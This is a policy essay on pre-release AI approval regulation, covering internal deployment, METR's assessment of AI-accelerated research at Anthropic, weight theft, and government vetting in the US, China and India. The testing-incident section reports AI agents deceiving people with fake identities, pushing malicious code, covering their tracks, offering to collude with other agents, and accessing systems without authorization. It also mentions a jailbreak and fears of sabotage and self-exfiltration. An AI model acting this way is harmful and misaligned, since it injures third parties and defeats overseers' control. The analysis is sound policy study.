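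## Harm that can come before a model is released

Even if every country adopted the same release veto, it would apply only once a developer had finished a model and wanted to release it. Some researchers think that is too late. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug that fails to reach the market sits on a shelf, with little risk that anyone will seize it and put it to another use. But an AI model works as soon as its training ends. The developer's staff can use it, a thief can copy it, and it can do damage during testing.

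Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens and companies that develop nuclear technology have to take precautions long before anyone has a product to sell. People who want an earlier approval requirement for AI argue that developers of the most capable models should have similar duties.

### Models at work inside the company

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, an organization that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, mapped the risks of internal deployment but acknowledged that outsiders know little about how developers use their own models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains how internal use differs from public use. A developer may configure a model differently for its own staff, perhaps with fewer filters. It may also give the model privileged access, for instance to its code and computing clusters, and use it for high-stakes work such as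 research on the next model. Users complain when a released chatbot misbehaves, and the company often fixes the problem, but nobody outside the company sees mistakes made during internal use.

One fear is that a model with this much access could sabotage research or copy its own weights to computers the developer doesn't control. Another is that the model could speed up work on its successor, so that developers' abilities grow faster than outsiders can follow.

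The best evidence on the second fear is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent over eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also considered 1.3 times or three times the old rate quite possible.

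METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It also found that AI on its own couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. So the acceleration came mostly from people using AI to do research faster.

The benchmark evidence is less solid than the headline figure suggests. Scores on Anthropic's combined index of many tests rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when every developer's models were included.

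Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could have attributed the change to a single jump. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration look more likely. A regulator that saw models only when developers applied to release them would have had the same difficulty telling the two apart.

### What Anthropic removed

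Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

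METR took no payment for the work, but it depends on developers for access, and it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect that access in future. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company. A regulator with a legal right to the data wouldn't need Anthropic's goodwill. It could also keep the data confidential, as the FDA does with manufacturing secrets, which would answer much of Anthropic's objection.

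In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and the company called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

A factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models.

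### How a veto could keep a model in-house for longer

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and plans to release it in February. A three-month review moves the release to May, so the developer has sole use of the model for four months instead of one. If the model doubles the developer's rate of progress, the developer makes as much progress in those three extra months as it would have made in six months without the model. It may have nearly finished the next model by the time it releases this one to the public.

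A refusal could extend this period indefinitely. It might also hurt the developer less than it does in models of approval. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a firm without approval earns nothing. But an AI developer can use the chips that would have served customers for its own research instead. If the release would have brought $2 billion in profit, and the same chips are worth $1.5 billion to the developer in faster research, a refusal costs it only $500 million. The veto then gives the developer less reason to make the model safe enough for release.

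Review would also delay the income that pays for research, which would have the opposite effect. Developers already hold back some models voluntarily, as Anthropic did with Mythos. It is therefore hard to predict how much a veto would add to the problem, but a regulator could reduce it by limiting what a developer may do with a model while its application is pending.

### Damage during testing

In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge in a simulated network, across 122 runs. It had left the internet connected so that the models could download tools, and had turned off the developers' misuse filters. Both were common practice. In ten of the runs, AI agents took action against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

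In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

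The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But in several cases only human vigilance kept the agent from succeeding. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour.

AISI's own mistakes contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But agents also went beyond it in runs with correct instructions. Mythos 5 also doesn't seem to have attacked only because it took the people for fictional characters. When AISI (2026) replayed the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate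 of attacks.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. In one case, Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and compromised a security company, according to Gooding's *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude's PyPI Attack* (2026).

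One of the four incidents took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic missed it in its first search, which covered about 141,000 records. The company found it only in August, while collecting records for METR, and then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A regulator would have wanted to hear about the incident at once, but Anthropic itself did not know about it for seven months.

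Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes milder cases. Claude models ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around limits on what they could download, and reached data that required a token or a fee. *Fortune* reported that month that the form was a false tip to the Philadelphia police about unsolved murders, which the site marked as spam. In another case, Claude bypassed a fee to collect Georgia vote counts for an internal statistics project, though Bot Mutiny notes that it did not access individual voter records. Anthropic rated the real-world impact of all these cases as minimal.

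Some of these models were already on the market, so the incidents show the dangers of testing and internal use in general more than the dangers of new models. The incidents still matter for approval regulation, because a veto makes developers run more tests, and the most informative tests of hacking ability use capable models without their usual safeguards. Drug law requires permission before the first human trial, and an AI law could similarly require approved containment before the riskiest evaluations. AISI has since added tighter internet controls and monitoring that can flag or block an agent during a test.

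### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole product and can remove its safeguards. Patents do little to prevent this because, as Carpenter and Ezell observe, intellectual property law addresses theft for profit more than theft for misuse. A company that sold a stolen drug would be sued, but a foreign intelligence service could use a stolen model in secret.

A model's weights are small enough to steal over the internet. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which a gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in a little over two hours. If the developer limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, the transfer takes more than eleven days, which gives security staff time to notice. Such limits are practical because a model's written answers are tiny compared with its weights. They don't help against an employee who carries the weights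 out on a storage drive.

Developers publish little about how well their defences work. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights and described five levels of security. The highest level would withstand the best operations of the most capable states, and they expected that reaching it would take years of further investment. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers and did not promise protection against the most sophisticated state programmes. Both accounts are old for this field. Defences have probably improved since, but so have attackers' hacking tools.

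Thieves would also learn from a regulator's refusal which models were worth stealing. To avoid making the problem worse, the regulator would have to set rules for storing a refused model or order the developer to delete it.

### Moving the gate to training or internal use

Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for a large training run, for certain later modifications, or for operating a large data centre.

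Requiring approval before training would be relatively easy to enforce, because large runs are hard to hide. But officials would have no model to test yet. They could examine the developer's plans, its security and the results from its previous model. Mark and Scher compare this with nuclear power, where a company needs one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it. They suggest that AI developers would need accident-prevention features such as air gaps, which keep computers off outside networks, and safeguards against copying model weights. Such a permit would control the developer's precautions, but officials would learn little about how the model would behave, and they would miss a dangerous model made by cheaply modifying an older one.

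Approving a training run could also cause a legal dispute, because a developer that had spent $1 billion on the run might claim a right to use the resulting model. Mark and Scher advise regulators to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

An approval rule for internal use could treat the day a model becomes available to most employees as its release date. METR used that day to place Anthropic's unreleased models on the same timeline as its public ones, so a developer can evidently supply it. A company could easily put off that date, however, while still using the model heavily, for example by letting only twenty researchers run a hundred thousand copies of it as agents. The computing power the model uses would be a better trigger, but the developer usually keeps those records, and a regulator would need inspectors inside the company to check them.

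Licensing the company or its data centres would deal with theft more directly. Inspectors can find out who has access to the weights, measure how fast data can leave, and hire hackers to attempt a break-in. They can do this without deciding what counts as a new model or predicting what it will do. But the inspections wouldn't show whether a model was speeding up research or was ready for a wider set of tasks.

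### Reports on internal use

Requiring reports would burden developers much less than any of these gates. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps*, current regulation requires little disclosure of internal use, and most duties start when a developer releases a system to others. California's SB 53 is a partial exception. Large frontier developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and how they secure unreleased weights. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests and gives the state no power to stop the internal use.

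The EU's position is less clear. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the compute threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before release. Under the AI Act, developers of such models must also assess risks that arise from development. But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and a model that a company uses only internally may never go on the market. *AI Behind Closed Doors* concludes only that some existing laws could in theory cover internal deployment.

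Reports are also limited by what the developer itself knows. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Surveys of this kind can be far off. Brinsa reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That is six times METR's estimate for the company's progress as a whole. A regulator would learn more from the underlying data, such as test scores for unreleased models and logs of what agents did. Outside reviewers with access to such data at OpenAI found weaknesses in its monitoring of internal agents.

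In their Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, Ziosi, Scott Singer and others expect that California will also need a response to AI that fully automates AI research. Quarterly summaries would be a slow warning if each generation of models took only a few months to build the next.

### Bans on certain development

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to a November article in *Reason* magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine objected that the listed traits would make some of today's AI illegal.

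Some parts of such a ban would be much easier to enforce than others. Officials could check a pause on large training runs by monitoring chips and electricity use. A ban on models with certain traits would be harder to enforce, because testing reveals those traits only after the developer has built the model. Casar also wants a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Officials would have to distinguish a researcher who uses a coding assistant from an AI that leads the research. Even with access to internal data, METR could only guess how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it.

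Mark and Scher also consider classifying dangerous AI research as secret, as American law does with nuclear weapons research. This would restrict the spread of methods that a thief or rival could use without stolen weights, but they expect courts to accept it much less readily than a requirement to get approval before releasing a model.

### How much danger depends on wide release

A defender of the release gate can reply that most harm depends on a model having many users. Suppose one person in a million would use a model to attempt a serious attack. The expected number of such people would be 100 among 100 million users, but only 0.003 among a developer's 3,000 employees. The company also knows who its employees are and can log what they do. Fraud, bad medical advice and most other everyday harms also grow with the number of users.

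The record so far supports this view. METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low even though the company was already using them heavily, and the testing incidents did little known damage. Release is also public, so a regulator can't miss it, whereas enforcing any earlier approval requirement depends on records or inspectors inside the company. An easily enforced requirement that covers most of the harm may therefore be more useful than one that covers all of it only in theory.

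The reply doesn't work for dangers that need only a few users. A foreign government has to steal a model only once. An agent with access to a developer's computing clusters could do serious damage even if the public can't use the model, and a model can speed up work on its successor with only a few hundred researchers using it. These risks were small in 2026, but they grow with a model's ability and with the amount of research it does. A release veto could still keep a criminal from renting such a model, but the developer wouldn't have to show a regulator anything until the model had spent months helping to build the next one.

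## What happened when governments vetted models before release

Three governments have blocked or delayed releases of AI models, or tried to. In 2026, the United States used export law against two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to hold back a third. Since 2023, China has required tests and a filing before a model's public launch. In March 2024, India demanded that companies get permission to release some models, but it dropped the demand two weeks later. All three governments had or claimed power over releases, but they differed greatly in how much they learned about the models and how much they explained.

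### From Mythos to the June executive order

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government when it restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, after contract talks broke down over the limits Anthropic wanted on military use of its models.

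In May, the White House adviser Kevin Hassett told Fox Business that the administration might issue an order allowing future models to be released only once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The agency most likely to do the testing, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was small. Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* reported that it had carried out 40 evaluations with about 30 staff and had received $30 million since 2024.

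President Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". The delay reportedly followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The version he signed on 2 June cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30 (Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026).

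*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) told several agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. The order set no limit on the time between that release and a public one.

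Section 3(c) of the executive order states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. WilmerHale told its clients in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government had no veto and that developers kept control of their release dates. That was a fair reading of the order, but section 5 left every department's existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

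### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against use for hacking. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June.

It was an "is-informed" letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department uses such letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without writing a rule for everyone. American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. So Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model.

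Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the compliance window at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

The administration gave two reasons but published no evidence for either. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the legal reason. In his letter, Lutnick noted a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg also saw a copy of the letter. Its report, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), says he cited the relevant laws and threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be true if Lutnick named the danger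 without saying what made it likely.

The other reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found prompts that made Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt essentially all new frontier releases.

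Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If this is right, the jailbreak gave a foreign intelligence service nothing it couldn't get elsewhere, and the order added very little protection against such a service.

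Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government has published no analysis of its own. The tests covered only the reported technique, so they couldn't rule out a worse one that nobody had found. Officials might reasonably have wanted time to check whether a model this good at hacking had weak safeguards. That would justify a short suspension better than a licence requirement with no end date.

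### How the controls ended

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved American companies and federal agencies. In his letter, he cited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

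He withdrew the controls completely on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The notice quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* refers to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, but it isn't clear how much of the change came from the new filter and how much from Anthropic's promises. These included providing computing power for official tests and giving the government earlier access to its most capable models.

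Members of Congress had objected before the controls ended. The US House of Representatives' *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent on 18 June, called the action a significant new use of export powers that raised questions for the whole industry. In August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) criticized a resolution negotiated "outside of public view".

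### OpenAI's staggered release

OpenAI had a milder experience with GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked it to stagger the launch, and on 26 June it gave access only to selected partners. Quartz (2026) reports that it selected 20 partners and that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer".

OpenAI confirmed in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had limited the preview at the government's request, and said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. CAISI ran more tests, with OpenAI engineers in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

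In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a source said the administration had given OpenAI the green light, but a White House official denied it: "No such permission is required or granted." The official called the testing voluntary and said the companies alone decided timing and scope. A week earlier, however, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*). The official's description may fit OpenAI, which complied with a request, but it doesn't fit Anthropic, which faced criminal penalties.

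### A review framework that stayed secret

The executive order gave the agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary review. At the end of July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed the review process and the definition of a frontier model as open questions. The White House then said it had met the deadline but wouldn't disclose what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

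On 4 August, officials briefed more than ten companies on the framework in a closed meeting. The fullest account is by 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Three senior officials were leading the work jointly, and the White House had put no single agency in charge. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, said that companies could not realistically refuse once the White House decided that a model was a security risk.

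Secrecy also favoured the companies that previewed the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the framework. The White House had still not done so on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

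At the end of September, the administration turned to promises by companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point commitment to internal controls and independent audits. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation. On 3 December, the signatories agreed to deadlines. By 31 December, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim for a first compliance review by an independent committee of its board.

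These pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. None of the pledges makes a release depend on a test result. In December 2026, the United States therefore had a voluntary review, a set of pledges, and an export power that Commerce could use again.

### The American case against the theory

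Commerce had something close to a veto over Fable and Mythos, but most of the other parts of approval regulation were missing.

| | Drug approval | Export controls on Fable and Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Published standard | Safe and effective for the stated use | None for AI models |
| Required tests | Trials that the sponsor plans with the agency | None named in advance |
| Record | An application file, and reviews that the FDA publishes after approval | Private letters and talks |
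| Reasons | A letter listing the deficiencies | A stated fear, without the evidence for it |
| Appeal | A hearing at the FDA, then the courts | Negotiation, since the export law rules out most court review |

The missing standard weakens the screening effect described in the economic models. Suppose a release would earn $2 billion, and tests and delay would cost $300 million. With a clear standard, a developer might give a safe model a 90% chance of passing and an unsafe one 10%. It expects to gain $1.5 billion by applying with the safe model and to lose $100 million by applying with the unsafe one, so it holds the unsafe one back. If the standard is secret, the developer might give either model a 50% chance. It would expect to gain $700 million from applying with either, so the regulator couldn't infer from an application whether the developer thinks the model is safe.

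There is a good argument for keeping some of the benchmark secret, because developers could train their models on published test questions and a hacking test might teach attackers something. But the government could publish the abilities it measures and the score that makes a model "covered" while keeping the tasks secret. One objection in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* is that most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so researchers may not know whether the order applies to the model they are training.

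#### Cato's charge and the administration's defence

The libertarian Cato Institute calls the result a licensing system in disguise, and in some ways worse than an open one. It opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but notes that the FDA must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under powers Congress has defined. Companies can see and challenge its reasons. In the Fable case, the public learned about the jailbreak from the press, and nobody outside the talks knew what would make the model acceptable again.

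Cato is right about the procedure but overreaches when it concludes that companies which refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic hadn't refused, and by its own account had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government. The case is better evidence that cooperating with the tests doesn't guarantee protection from a sudden shutdown. Cato also treats the shutdown as part of the order's evaluation process, although Lutnick acted under export law and the review framework didn't exist yet.

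The administration says that the review is voluntary and that export controls answered a separate threat to national security. Export law is meant to keep dangerous technology from foreign militaries, and officials often can't publish intelligence. Emergency powers, which drug law also has, are useful if someone finds a serious flaw three days after a release and a normal review would take months. But Lutnick's order covered every foreign national in the world, including those in allied countries, and fear of Chinese or Russian military intelligence alone doesn't easily explain that.

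Cato and Anthropic both want Congress to write a law with clear limits. Anthropic would let the government block unsafe releases under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", while Cato would rather keep any such power as small as possible.

#### The proposed repairs

The Federation of American Scientists would keep the executive order but change two parts of it. Besides having federally funded research centres check the NSA's assessments, it wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organization does. At present, nobody can tell whether a hospital or power company without early access failed a requirement or was overlooked. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decisions. Using the research centres would add time and cost, but the Federation considers this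 manageable because the centres it names already work for the Defense Department.

Published criteria would help with a case like GPT-5.6, where officials approved customers one at a time. They wouldn't have helped Anthropic in June, because both changes apply to the voluntary review, not the export power.

### China's tests before a public launch

China publishes its standard for assessing generative AI services before release. Under rules in force since 15 August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it launches a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, this covers almost any public chatbot. TC260-003, a technical standard from early 2024, set out the assessment until November 2025, when a national standard with the same general approach replaced it.

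The 2024 standard lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, harm to other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company, or an outside assessor it hires, then has to meet these pass marks:

| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
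| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last test stops a company from passing by refusing everything. Some of its questions are about Chinese politics, history and culture, so the service has to discuss these subjects without giving forbidden answers.

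A service can score well on average and still have a serious weakness. If 1,000 questions are spread evenly over 31 risks, each risk gets about 32. A service that failed every question on three of the risks would give about 97 bad answers and still pass that test with a score just over 90%. The company also writes its own question bank, so it can prepare the service to pass. The authorities partly address this by testing the service themselves before they accept the filing.

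The published marks don't make the process fully predictable. In July 2024, the *Financial Times* reported that an AI company had failed its first review without a clear explanation, had to ask other companies what might be wrong, and passed months later on its second attempt. This is one anonymous account, but it suggests that officials use judgement beyond the written standard.

The authorities had accepted 302 filings by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and a total of 346 by the end of March 2025. The total has grown since. The government publishes lists of the services it accepts but not of those it turns away, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate or find out how many companies gave up.

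For a regulator worried about catastrophe, the main gap is that the required tests don't cover catastrophic risks. Under the 2024 standard, companies should pay attention to models that deceive people or copy themselves, and to the use of AI for malware or biological and chemical weapons, but the standard sets no test or pass mark for any of these dangers. The 2023 rules also exempt research and internal use that doesn't provide a service to the public in mainland China. Because the rules regulate services, a chatbot's filing gives foreign governments little information about what someone could do with the same model's published weights.

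### India's two-week permission rule

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering users any "under-testing" or unreliable AI model. Platforms also had to label such models as fallible and report back within 15 days. The advisory came days after a minister accused Google of breaking Indian law because its Gemini chatbot gave an unflattering answer when asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

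The ministry didn't define "under-testing" or say which tests would be enough, how to apply or how long a decision would take. Lawyers questioned whether it had the legal power to require permission. After founders and investors protested, the minister said on 4 March that the rule was aimed at large platforms and not start-ups. On 15 March, the ministry issued a new advisory that dropped the permission requirement and kept the labels.

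A permission rule without tests gives developers no reason to produce better evidence, because they don't know what evidence would count. On the strictest reading, India's rule would also have covered every model, since all are unreliable to some degree and developers keep testing them after release. India's experience is weak evidence about approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it, but it shows how quickly a government may retreat from a rule it hasn't prepared to administer.

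### Information, delay and political use

The American government did get information. The pressure on Anthropic led to a comparison with other models, new safeguards, CAISI tests of those safeguards and a promise of earlier access. But all of this happened after Fable's release, and the public learned about it mostly from the developer. China gets a standard file from every company before launch, though the file mainly describes the content a service will produce. India had no time to collect much information.

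The American delays were far shorter than the ten-month drug reviews that critics of approval fear. The export controls lasted 18 days, or about 6% of the life of a model that stays current for ten months, and OpenAI's public launch came 13 days after its preview. But Anthropic had to withdraw a model that people and companies were already using, with almost no notice. Businesses can plan around a fixed three-month review more easily than around a sudden withdrawal.

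China's delays are harder to measure. Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, more than five months later. The government was still writing the rules for most of that time, so the wait may be a poor guide to how long later filings took.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes political retaliation a reasonable suspicion. The company had also resisted administration requests to pull Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). OpenAI, which had no comparable dispute, got a request instead of an order. But OpenAI hadn't yet released its model, so officials could ask it to wait. A company that works closely with Anthropic had also made a specific report about Fable's safeguards. Without a published standard, nobody can check whether officials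 would have treated another developer the same way.

In China, political control is an open purpose of the tests, so a company that blocks forbidden opinions is doing what the regulator wants. In India, the timing suggests that one chatbot's answer about the prime minister influenced a rule for the whole industry. A law could make it harder to use vetting for political ends by listing the dangers a regulator may consider and requiring written reasons, but none of the governments in these three cases tried this.

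We also can't tell from these cases whether any of the actions prevented harm. Nobody knows what attackers would have done with Fable during the 18 days, and both American delays happened within a few weeks, under one administration, and affected two developers. Officials relied on emergency powers and informal requests, so we can't infer how developers would behave if they knew the standard years in advance. Chinese developers do know much of their country's standard, but it doesn't test for the hacking and weapons abilities that led Washington to act.
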